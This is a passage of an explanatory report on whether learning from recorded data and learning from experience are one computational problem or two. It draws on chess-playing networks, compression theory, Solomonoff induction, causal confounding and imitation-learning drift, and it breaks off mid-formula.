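# Pattern-Compression Intelligence and Experiential Intelligence: One Computational Problem or Two

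## What separates learning from records from learning from experience?

*Pattern-compression intelligence* is the ability a system gains by learning to predict, and so to represent compactly, a large body of recorded human knowledge. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, get most of their breadth from this kind of prediction. *Experiential intelligence* is the ability a system gains by acting, observing the consequences and adapting its later behaviour to them. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess this way by playing against itself.

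Researchers disagree over whether learning from records and learning from experience are two computational problems or two views of one. A computational problem specifies what a system has to work out and from what information, but not the method for doing so. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning by trial and error, Sutton and Barto (2018) warn that the term covers a problem, a family of methods and a field of research, and that failing to distinguish them causes much confusion. It is easy to confuse problems with methods here too. Engineers use a different training method for each kind of learning, but the number of methods does not determine the number of problems, and it still would not if one method handled both.

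Chess is a convenient test case, because people have trained machines on it in both ways and the rules leave no doubt about who won. (Older programs did neither. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined a search through possible continuations with a formula for scoring positions, a design that Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces back to Alan Turing.)

### Learning chess from a library

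A neural network can be trained on records of other people's games without ever playing one itself. The experiments in *Transcendence* (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network that also underlies language models. They used about a billion human games from Lichess, an online chess site, written as text strings such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6".

Training splits the text into *tokens*, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) uses single characters as tokens for chess, but for simplicity this example treats a whole move as one token. After 1.e4 e5, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, such as 0.60 for the knight move Nf3, 0.10 for the bishop move Bc4, and the remainder spread over everything else. The training program then compares these probabilities with the move the player made.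 If the player chose Nf3, the error, or *loss*, is −ln 0.60, about 0.51. If the player chose Bc4, it is −ln 0.10, about 2.30. The program calculates how each of the network's *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, contributed to the loss, and changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. This makes the recorded move more probable and the alternatives less so, with larger adjustments when the network had given the recorded move a low probability.

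This is *next-token prediction*, which means training a model to assign high probability to the piece of text that comes next. Over a whole library, training minimises the loss, which is the sum of −log p(m | s), where s is a position and m is the move somebody made in it. A network with a lower loss could be used to compress the same library into a smaller file, because an ideal code uses about −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. In the example, Nf3 takes 0.74 bits and Bc4 takes 3.32.

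The formula has no term for winning. Frisoni and colleagues treat this as the basic difference between chess language models, which maximise the likelihood of the recorded moves, and chess engines, which maximise results. The difference is easy to see in Maia-3, a network that Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained in *Chessformer* to predict human moves from the position and both players' ratings. It predicts the move the person played 57.1 per cent of the time. To predict a beginner's moves accurately, it has to predict the beginner's blunders too.

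A model that predicts moves can also play the game if someone samples moves from it and makes them on the board. Used this way, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Learning a policy by predicting what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation is called *behaviour cloning*.

### Learning chess by playing

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is learning by trial and error which actions lead to more reward over time. Nobody tells the learner which action was right. It receives an observation (the position), takes an action (a move), and eventually gets a *reward*, a number that measures how well things went. A learning rule then changes the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the process repeats.

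In chess the reward may arrive only at the end of the game, as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, so it does not show which of forty moves deserved the credit. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses a common solution, in which the network also estimates v, the expected result for the player whose turn it is. The *advantage* A of a move is the player's expected result after the move minus the expected result before it. If v was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's v is 0.40 afterwards, the player's expected result is now 0.60 and the advantage is +0.10. The learning rule then increases the average of A × log p(m | s) over the moves that the network itself tried.

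Learning from a library of recorded moves and reinforcement learning (RL) both use the logarithm of the probability of a move. In RL, the move comes from the learner's own play instead of a stranger's, and the logarithm is multiplied by A, a measure of how well the move turned out. If A is 1 for every move and the moves come from a library, the RL rule becomes behaviour cloning. The two formulas are similar, but a small change in a formula can make a very large difference to what a system has to find out.

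A learner that relies on experience has to *explore*, which means choosing actions for the information they bring rather than for their immediate reward. A policy can earn rewards only from the moves it tries. If the probability of a good move falls to zero, its reward never appears again and no later update can restore the move, a failure that Miłosz and colleagues call "self-sealing". Learning from a library of games avoids this failure because the library holds the same games whatever the network predicts.

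AlphaZero showed how much a program can learn from its own experience. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it started with random moves, knowing only the rules of chess. It played about 44 million games against itself in about nine hours, according to figures that *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) takes from that paper. It then beat Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time.

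### Weights and context

Training changes a system's weights, which usually stay fixed while people use it. But the output also depends on the *context*, the material in the model's current input, which changes constantly. *In-context learning* is adaptation to the context while the weights stay fixed. Chess language models do something similar. Frisoni and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that these models predict weaker moves when the earlier moves in a game were weak. This is real adaptation, but it improves the models' predictions without improving their play.

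People disagree about how much adaptation of this kind counts as learning from experience. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models do not change when something unexpected happens. Patel answered that they do, within their context. A model working on a mathematics problem, he said, will drop an approach that fails and start another. Sutton's own written definition supports Patel's view. A footnote in Silver and Sutton (2025), *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay with the RL researcher David Silver, allows an RL algorithm to adapt by any means, whether by updating weights or in context from the environment's feedback. A language model that runs a command, gets an error message and tries a different command meets that description for as long as the message stays in its input. But it lacks *continual learning*,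 which goes on throughout a system's working life without a separate training phase.

### Four senses of "separate"

In the same interview, Sutton described what language models learn from as "here's a situation, and here's what a person did". Learning from experience means doing things and seeing what happens. The contrast is a good one, but it combines several claims, some of which could be true without the others.

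One difference is where the data come from. The network in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) predicts human moves, and the number of human games on the internet limits how well it does so; doubling the network's size made little difference. Self-play has no such limit, since a program can always play another game. But Monroe and colleagues say that generating games takes by far the most computation of any part of the AlphaZero recipe, often with hundreds of network evaluations for a single position. They avoided that computation by training on stored games from an earlier self-play run, so their network learned from records of another network's experience.

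The objectives may also differ, since training on records rewards predicting the recorded moves, while training on experience can reward winning. How much this matters depends on how well the recorded players play. Miłosz and colleagues began with a network that had learned to imitate a very strong chess search, then trained it by self-play for wins, draws and losses. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Because the network had already learned from such strong play, about two thousand further training steps had little to improve, whereas a network trained on beginners' games would have far more to gain.

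A stronger claim is that one problem is provably harder than the other, in the data or computing time that any algorithm would need. Suppose a chess position contains a forced win three moves deep, with exactly one winning move at each step and 20 legal moves, the figure that Monroe and colleagues use as a conservative average. A learner that moves at random finds the whole line about once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts, and every further step multiplies that by 20. A learner that imitates needs only one recorded game containing the line. The number of attempts also depends on *coverage*, the probability that a starting model gives to the responses or action sequences a good policy would choose. If the model already gives each right move a probability of one half, it finds the line about once in eight attempts. This example doesn't prove anything about chess in general, because a good player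 can recognise progress long before checkmate. A theorem would have to show that no algorithm can avoid needing the extra data or computing time.

Finally, prediction and trial and error might need different network designs, different learning rules or, in animals, different brain circuits. Chess gives some evidence that they don't need different designs. Monroe and colleagues used one architecture both for Maia-3 and for a network that added more than 100 points of Elo, the chess rating scale, to the engine Leela Chess Zero. Both networks learned by imitation, the stronger one by imitating the searches in stored self-play games, so this shows a shared design but not a shared learning rule. Miłosz and colleagues then used RL to train a network with the same architecture, adjusting the weights that imitation had set.

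Two systems can therefore be the same in one sense and different in another. Maia-3 and its stronger counterpart share a mechanism but differ in their data sources and targets. Whether they are one problem or two depends on which sense is meant.

### Where the line blurs

The boundary between records and experience is blurry. Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people will probably not be enough to produce superhuman ability in many important fields, but they concede in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, some of which comes from interacting with people.

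They care whether a signal measures a consequence. A *grounded reward* is measured from events in the environment rather than from a person's advance judgement of an action. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was good supplies a grounded reward, but an expert who approves of the cake after reading the recipe does not. In chess, the result of the game is grounded, but a coach's mark for a move is not, even if the coach is very good.

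Half the moves in any chess game are the opponent's replies, so a network that learns to predict both sides from game records learns what tends to follow a move. Frisoni and colleagues had to exclude the opponent's moves from the loss so that each network would learn one grandmaster's style. Sutton told Patel that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen, and so has no *world model*, meaning a learned model that predicts what will happen, including what will follow from the agent's own actions. That distinction looks too sharp for chess records, although they don't contain replies to moves that nobody in them played.

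Self-play also relies heavily on prediction. Monroe and colleagues describe the training loop in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. The network suggests moves, a search improves on them by looking ahead, and copies of this combined system play each other. The network then learns to predict which moves the search chose and who won. This is imitation learning in which the system generates the moves it imitates, and those moves get better as the network improves.

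### How developers train a language model

Current frontier language models go through both kinds of learning in a fairly standard order. The first and largest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in recorded data, mostly text that people wrote. The result is a *base model*, a language model that has been pretrained but has not yet had any reinforcement learning. It continues whatever text it receives, much as the chess network continues a game.

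Developers then fine-tune the model on good answers from human experts, which is behaviour cloning again, and on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This is trial and error, because the model produces answers and receives a reward. But Silver and Sutton point out that the judges usually rate an answer without seeing what would happen if someone acted on it, so the reward is not grounded in real consequences.

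A further stage of RL uses outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a proof is valid or whether code runs. The Decoder's article *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* credits RL for the newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system.

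A frontier model's success is therefore poor evidence for either side taken alone. To learn which stage produced an ability, researchers have to compare a model before and after RL, or build a system trained without the records. The order of the stages also matters, because RL starts with the base model as its policy. Patel thinks pretraining lets a model get some answers right at the outset, which gives RL something to reward. Miłosz and colleagues found an example of this dependence in their chess experiment, where self-play recovered winning moves that the starting network had ranked second or third, but none that it had given a probability below about 0.05.

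## Why does predicting human text produce general ability, and does it have a ceiling?

The usual explanation of why next-token prediction produces general ability comes from data compression. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about large language models, calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. This view rests on an exact equivalence between predicting a text and compressing it, and on a much looser argument about what it takes to predict human text.

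### Predicting and compressing

A string of b binary digits can pick out one of 2^b equally likely possibilities, so identifying an event of probability 1/8 takes three digits. By the same reasoning, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, as in the earlier chess example. That is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 6.6 bits for 0.01.

A sender can't transmit 0.15 of a binary digit, but a method called *arithmetic coding* lets such fractions add up over a long message. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 1/2 at every step, and B and C 1/4 each, and the message is AB. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to these probabilities, so that A gets 0 to 0.5. The sender then divides A's interval in the same way, and B gets 0.25 to 0.375. The numbers that begin 0.010 in binary fill exactly this interval, so the sender transmits 010, which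 is one digit for A and two for B. A receiver with the same model reconstructs the intervals and recovers the message. Intervals rarely match a string of binary digits this exactly, but the mismatch adds only a bit or two to the whole message.

Better prediction therefore means a shorter code, as long as the model's confidence is justified. If A turns up 90 per cent of the time and B the other 10, a model that assigns those probabilities uses 0.47 bits per letter on average. An overconfident model that gives A a probability of 0.99 uses 0.68, because B now needs a much longer code. No model can average less than 0.47 bits on this source. This minimum is the source's *entropy*, the unpredictability that no model can remove.

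The average code length is the training loss measured in bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) show in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that a compressor can also be used to predict. If adding a letter to a file makes the compressed file three bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that letter a probability of 1/8. They used the ordinary compression program gzip in this way to fill in the missing halves of photographs, with very noisy results.

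Predicting text rewards general ability because people have written about nearly everything, so a single objective covers a very wide range of skills. Suppose a text contains the line "7907 × 7919 = 62615533". A model that can't do arithmetic and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits needs 3.3 bits to encode each digit of the answer, or nearly 27 in all. A model that can multiply needs almost none. The same holds for grammar, the plots of novels and the outcomes of chemical reactions, since anything that helps determine the next word can shorten the code. But some skills are rewarded more than others. Spelling saves a little on every line, which adds up over a whole text. Long multiplication saves a lot but is useful on very few lines, so training with limited resources may never produce that skill.

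### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that takes this idea to its limit. It uses every predictor that anyone could write as a computer program, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. For a sequence x, it assigns the probability

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x),

where the sum runs over all such programs q, ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, and q(x) is the probability that q gives to the sequence. A 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. If the 30-bit program gives the data more than 1,024 times the probability, it overtakes. The formula is a version of Occam's razor in which the data can overrule the preference for simplicity, at a fixed exchange rate.

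The predictor, known as *Solomonoff induction*, comes with a remarkable guarantee, and the proof takes two lines. No term in the sum is negative, so S(x) is at least as large as any one of them:

S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × q(x), and therefore −log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

However long the sequence gets, the ideal predictor uses at most ℓ(q) more bits in total than q does. If q is 1,000 bits long, for example, the excess is at most 1,000 bits.

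If a program μ describes the random process that generates the data, this becomes a bound on the prediction errors. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, Pinsker's inequality implies that the expected sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, over all steps, is at most ℓ(μ) × (ln 2)/2. For a 1,000-bit program, that is about 347. An infinite sequence of squared errors can have a finite sum only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictor ends up with the right probabilities without anyone telling it what kind of data to expect.

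No computer can run this predictor, because that would require running every possible program, including those that never finish. Program lengths also depend on the choice of programming language. But the theorem does establish that a sufficiently good general predictor exists in principle, and that it works by finding short explanations. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines the same predictor with a rule for choosing actions.

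Solomonoff's formula penalises long programs, but the loss used in real training does not depend on the size of the network, so a large enough network could memorise products instead of learning to multiply. *Prequential coding*, which Delétang and colleagues describe but did not use, partly solves this problem. The sender trains a network on the data while sending them, and the receiver repeats the same training. The total length of the message is the length of the training script plus the sum of the losses, each measured on a piece of text before the network has learned from it. The billions of weights add nothing to this total, since the receiver can rebuild them. A network can't have memorised a text it has not yet seen, so a low total suggests that it has found rules that carry over to new text.

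### Do better compressors score higher on tests?

People proposed using compression to measure machine intelligence long before chatbots. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea from Matt Mahoney's 1999 text-compression tests to the 2006 Hutter Prize, which rewards programs that compress an extract from Wikipedia.

Delétang and colleagues used large language models to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, reduced the text to 8.3 per cent of its original size, against 32.3 per cent for gzip. Though trained mostly on text, it also reduced the images to 48.0 per cent and the speech to 21.0 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4 and 16.4.) The best results for the specialised formats were 58.5 per cent for PNG on the images and 30.3 per cent for FLAC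 on the speech. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia compressed it well but roughly doubled the size of the images. The researchers attribute the difference to in-context learning, in which the large model learns an image's statistics from the part already in its input.

These figures leave out the size of the model. If Chinchilla's weights count as part of the compressed file, the gigabyte of text grows to about 140 times its original size. The compression result is evidence that prediction learned from text carries over to other kinds of data, which is a form of generality, but it isn't evidence that the model is a short explanation of that data.

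Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score better on benchmarks. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models from different organisations needed to encode recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, chosen to be newer than the training data. The correlation between these figures and average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each area, where −1 would mean that scores rise in a perfect straight line as the number of bits falls. A straight line predicted the average scores to within about three percentage points, which is very close given that rewording a question can shift a score by two points.

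The relationship weakened considerably, however, when the text didn't match the skill, as when Huang and colleagues compared models' compression of computer code with their scores on general knowledge tests. In mathematics, they left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which had probably seen some of the test questions during training. They also tested only base models, reasoning that a fine-tuned model no longer predicts arbitrary text, so the result can't show what reinforcement learning adds.

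*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the coding comparison with newer models and at first found no clear correlation. Formatting was part of the problem. One model's answers came out blank on 136 problems in a benchmark, and a short extra round of training on the expected format cut that to one. With this correction and a wider set of tasks and programming languages, the correlation returned at −0.956, but with the logarithm of the score rather than the score itself. On such a curve, each equal saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so later savings add more points than earlier ones. The logarithmic fit had an error of 0.057 and the straight line 0.115, but the two errors appear to be in different units, so this comparison is only rough. The curve must eventually flatten, since no score can exceed 100 per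 cent.

So the correlation has held, at least for base models and matching text. It doesn't prove that compression produces the ability, because models with more weights and more training data both compress better and score higher. Good predictors of text also have an advantage on benchmarks that has little to do with intelligence in general, since a benchmark question is text whose continuation is the answer. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that definitions of intelligence as prediction fail to explain how predictions turn into behaviour or benefit, and benchmarks of this kind hardly test that step.

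### The argument for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton have several reasons for doubting that imitation can produce superhuman ability, and they are worth keeping apart.

Their simplest argument is that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system. Their more interesting arguments would apply even if the supply of text were unlimited. One is that new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people currently understand, so the existing record can't contain them. Another is that the record contains mistakes. They suggest that a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by the spirits in things, one trained on texts from 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making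 hypotheses, running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. A system that can't do this, however sophisticated, becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Silver makes the same point with the example of a model that learns from people who all believe the Earth is flat.

People who believe in compression can accept this argument's standard, that intelligence must go beyond the record. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) presents compression as a universal principle for learning from data, and it defines intelligence as the ability to develop new knowledge or correct existing knowledge. The dispute is therefore over how far beyond the record a predictor can get.

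The history of science supports Silver and Sutton less than their examples suggest. Johannes Kepler discovered that Mars moves in an ellipse largely by working through Tycho Brahe's records of the planet's positions. The discovery required observations, but Kepler didn't have to make them himself. A library from a society of flat-Earthers might likewise include ships' logs and notes on lunar eclipses, and a round Earth might be the shortest explanation of them. A very good predictor could then represent the Earth as round and still complete the sentence "The Earth is" with "flat", because that is what the writers would have put. Nobody knows whether a real network would do this, but the example shows that a model's output can be wrong even when its internal representation is right.

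### Prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text may take more intelligence than the process that generated it, so a system trained on human text doesn't necessarily have a human-level task. A writer who wants to produce the line "62615533 = 7907 × 7919" can choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and has to find the factors to predict the rest, which is much harder. His less artificial examples are news reports and the results sections of scientific papers. Scientists can run an experiment and write down what happened, but predicting the result in advance requires some knowledge of the world.

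The objective therefore has no built-in ceiling. Training rewards better predictions until the loss reaches the entropy of the text, and nothing ties that limit to the ability of the cleverest author. In the primes example, the factors have no entropy once the product is given, because the product determines them. The example of scientific results also weakens the claim about inherited errors, since a paper can report a measurement that contradicts its authors' theory, and training rewards the model for predicting the measurement.

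But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Yudkowsky grants that a GPT model won't factor large numbers, and the same may be true of many other abilities a perfect predictor would need. His argument also covers only what a model must work out to predict text, so how the model behaves when used is a separate question. A model that perfectly predicted beginners' chess moves would still play like a beginner if it used those predictions to choose its own moves. Delétang and colleagues add that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a good compressor will generate good text, since small errors can accumulate during generation.

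### Outplaying the players in the data

*Transcendence* tests this ceiling on output directly, using the chess transformers introduced in the previous section. It trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500, then measured each model's rating in 300 games against the engine Stockfish. The models had no board or rules to consult, and a model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

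The paper first proves that a model trained by plain imitation can't outperform the best expert it learns from. In the paper's idealised setting, several experts label the same situations equally often, and the model learns their average behaviour perfectly. If three players find the best move 50, 40 and 30 per cent of the time, the model finds it 40 per cent of the time. The best expert always does at least as well as the model, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it.

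The proof no longer applies if the model chooses its moves slightly differently. Language models have a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, the model samples moves in proportion to their probabilities, while close to 0 it almost always takes the most probable one. Suppose the players chose the best move 40 per cent of the time and scattered their other choices over a dozen different moves. The best move is then the most popular, and at low temperature the model plays it nearly every time, because the players in effect vote and their individual mistakes cancel out.

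At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions where a blunder would have done serious harm. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the first model's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The experimenters think these players' moves vary too little, because stronger players more often choose the same move in a given position. They also suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. The 2000-rated player presumably knows something that 1500-rated players don't, so a vote among 1500-rated players won't reveal it.

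*Transcendence* therefore shows that a model can outperform the best individual in its data, but shared ignorance still sets a ceiling. If every author believes that the Earth is flat, lowering the temperature only makes the model give that answer more consistently. The paper states that its effect comes from removing errors and that it offers no evidence of novel solutions beyond those of a human expert.

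Models can also gain by combining what different people know. The same paper proves that if each expert is right about one part of a subject and guesses at random elsewhere, a low-temperature model can outperform all of them. Imitating ordinary text may work better than the first proof assumes, because chemists write most of the text about chemistry, and the paper says that weighting experts by their competence might help even without a low temperature. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish *skill denoising*, *skill selection* and *skill generalization*, and study them with simulated experts who each write from their own part of a network of facts. They find that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

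Generalization matters most for the claim that undiscovered things are missing from the record. Suppose one author writes that a substance blocks a certain enzyme, and another writes that blocking the enzyme relieves a disease. Neither has written that the substance might be a treatment, but their texts together suggest it. Much of mathematics is similar, since an unproved theorem already follows from axioms in the record. AI systems have recently made mathematical discoveries, but frontier models have had reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Silver and Sutton's argument doesn't rule out discoveries that the record implies but doesn't state.

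Some discoveries aren't implied by anything people have written, and for these, predicting text does have a ceiling. Suppose two programs in Solomonoff's sum give every recorded text the same probability but disagree about an experiment nobody has run. The texts change both programs' weights by the same factor, so the ratio between the weights is still the one set by the programs' lengths. If the shorter program is wrong about the experiment, more computing power or further study of the same texts won't correct it. Someone has to run the experiment, and a system that only reads must wait for a person to do so and publish the result.

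## What does good action require that good prediction does not?

A model can predict recorded data perfectly and still choose bad actions. The data may not show what caused what, small errors may lead the model into situations the data doesn't cover, and an agent sees the results of only the actions it tries. These are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

### The wrong treatment

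Suppose a hospital has two treatments for a disease, and B is better than A for every kind of patient. Among mild cases, 95 per cent recover under B and 90 per cent under A. Among severe cases, 55 per cent recover under B and 40 per cent under A. Doctors save B for the patients who need it most, so they give A to 90 per cent of mild patients and only 10 per cent of severe ones. The hospital's records list each patient's treatment and outcome but not the severity. With 1,000 patients of each kind, the recoveries look like this:

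| | Mild | Severe | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded under A | 810 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Recorded under B | 95 of 100 | 495 of 900 | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| If everyone got A | 900 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) |
| If everyone got B | 950 of 1,000 | 550 of 1,000 | 1,500 of 2,000 (75%) |

A model trained on these records will predict recovery for 85 per cent of the patients who get A and 59 per cent of those who get B. Both predictions are correct and will stay correct as long as the doctors prescribe in the same way. But a hospital that used them to choose a treatment would give everyone A and cure 65 per cent of patients, when giving everyone B would have cured 75 per cent.

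More records of the same kind wouldn't help. A second disease, with no mild or severe form, could produce identical records because A really does cure 85 per cent of patients and B 59 per cent. The right choice for that disease would be A, whereas for the first it is B.

If the hospital starts recording severity, a model can work out the recovery rate for each group and then average over all patients, rather than over the patients who happened to get each treatment:

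P(recover | B) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59

P(recover | do(B)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.75

The *do* marks an action that somebody imposes from outside, regardless of what normally leads to it. The hospital could also choose each patient's treatment by tossing a coin, so that severity no longer affects the choice. This would be a randomised trial, and a model that reads the published results can learn that B is better without treating any patients.

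### When a model's own choices count as evidence

A related mistake appears when a model acts by sampling from its own predictions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and opens that box every time. A model watches many of these games but never learns what the expert was told. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and will always find the prize. When the model then plays by itself, it opens a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

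The expert's choice of box was evidence about where the prize was, but the model's own random choice is not. A model that conditions on everything in its input treats both choices as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues call a *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, in the sense of *do* above, so that the model learns only from what it finds in the box and not from having chosen it.

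In a footnote they describe self-delusion as unrelated to confounding in observational data, which is the problem in the hospital example. In both cases, though, a hidden fact influenced both the recorded choice and the result. The difference is that a self-delusion can reinforce itself, because each choice goes back into the model's input and affects the next one.

Ortega and colleagues show this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. A somewhat careless expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model that has learned from this expert tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is a third as likely on the best machine as on any other, so the odds that the best machine is machine 3 rather than, say, machine 1 should fall to a third of what they were. But the expert would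 have picked machine 3 six times as often if it were the best. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also multiplies the odds by six. The two changes together double the odds, so the model becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

In one of the three twenty-round runs the paper prints, the model picked machine 3 nineteen times and won five times. In another, it settled on a different wrong machine. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs. Three short runs don't establish how often the model settles on a wrong machine, but the arithmetic shows why it can.

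Language models can make the same error. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, a statement naming a paper's author is good evidence, because the people who write such statements usually know who the author was. The model's guess is now part of its context, and the model treats it as the same kind of evidence when making later predictions. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the input already makes the hidden fact clear, and larger when the input is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

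They also argue that recorded demonstrations can't in general solve the problem, even in unlimited quantities. Once the learner acts differently from the expert, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Another recording that starts with the learner's action may come from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. Their own training method needs an expert on hand who can say what he or she would have done at each step.

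Douglas and colleagues show that a model doesn't need the expert if it trains repeatedly on its own actions and their results. They also find a version of the problem in which the hidden fact is how good the player is. In their example, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Diamonds is therefore the best first move if the player then chooses diamonds twice more.

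A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with diamonds win, and two thirds of all winning games start with hearts. When asked to play as a winner would, the model starts with hearts two thirds of the time, even though it would always have kept playing diamonds if it had started with them. In effect, it chooses its first move as if a worse player would make the next two.

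Retraining the model on the games it wins fixes this quickly. When the model plays, starting with diamonds always wins and starting with hearts wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that it starts with diamonds, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also trains a model on its own outputs, which Douglas and colleagues suggest is one reason it makes predictive models better at acting.

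### Drifting off the demonstrated path

A model that copies a demonstrator can drift from the demonstrated path even when it sees everything the demonstrator saw. Suppose it has learned to steer by behaviour cloning and has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step. The probability that it stays on the path for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 500 steps, it is less than 1 per cent.

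Even a minor mistake can take the model off the demonstrator's path and into situations that may never occur in the recordings. The 1 per cent error rate applies only to situations that the demonstrator got into, so the model's error rate in other situations could be anything. In next-token training, mistakes can't lead the model off the path, because it gets the true text up to each point, whatever it predicted earlier.

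*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the damage. If the policy errs with probability ε per step on the demonstrator's path, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then its total loss over T steps exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10 over 100 steps and 40 over 200. It grows with the square of the length because a longer task offers more chances to make the first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to affect. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the bounds would be 0.1 and 0.2.

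In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out that some tasks are this bad and propose a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first copies some demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains on the old and new data together, and the process repeats. If an expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is now about uTε, which grows in proportion to the length of the task.

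One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A program that learned only from a person's driving kept falling off. More laps of demonstration didn't help, because the laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the program stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A program that learned only by copying the expert often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. It learned to get free only with methods that let it act for itself during training.

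DAgger combines the two kinds of learning that this report compares. The learner's own actions determine which situations it trains on, as in learning from experience, but it still learns by predicting an expert's actions and receives no reward. So drift is a reason to let a learner act during training, but not necessarily a reason to use reinforcement learning.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, have since shown that the growth with length isn't inevitable. The older argument holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues ask instead how likely the copy is to depart from the expert at any point in a whole episode. They assume that the learner minimises the same logarithmic loss as a language model, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the expert's policy is one of a finite set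 Π that the learner could represent. With n demonstrations, the learner's expected shortfall in reward is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

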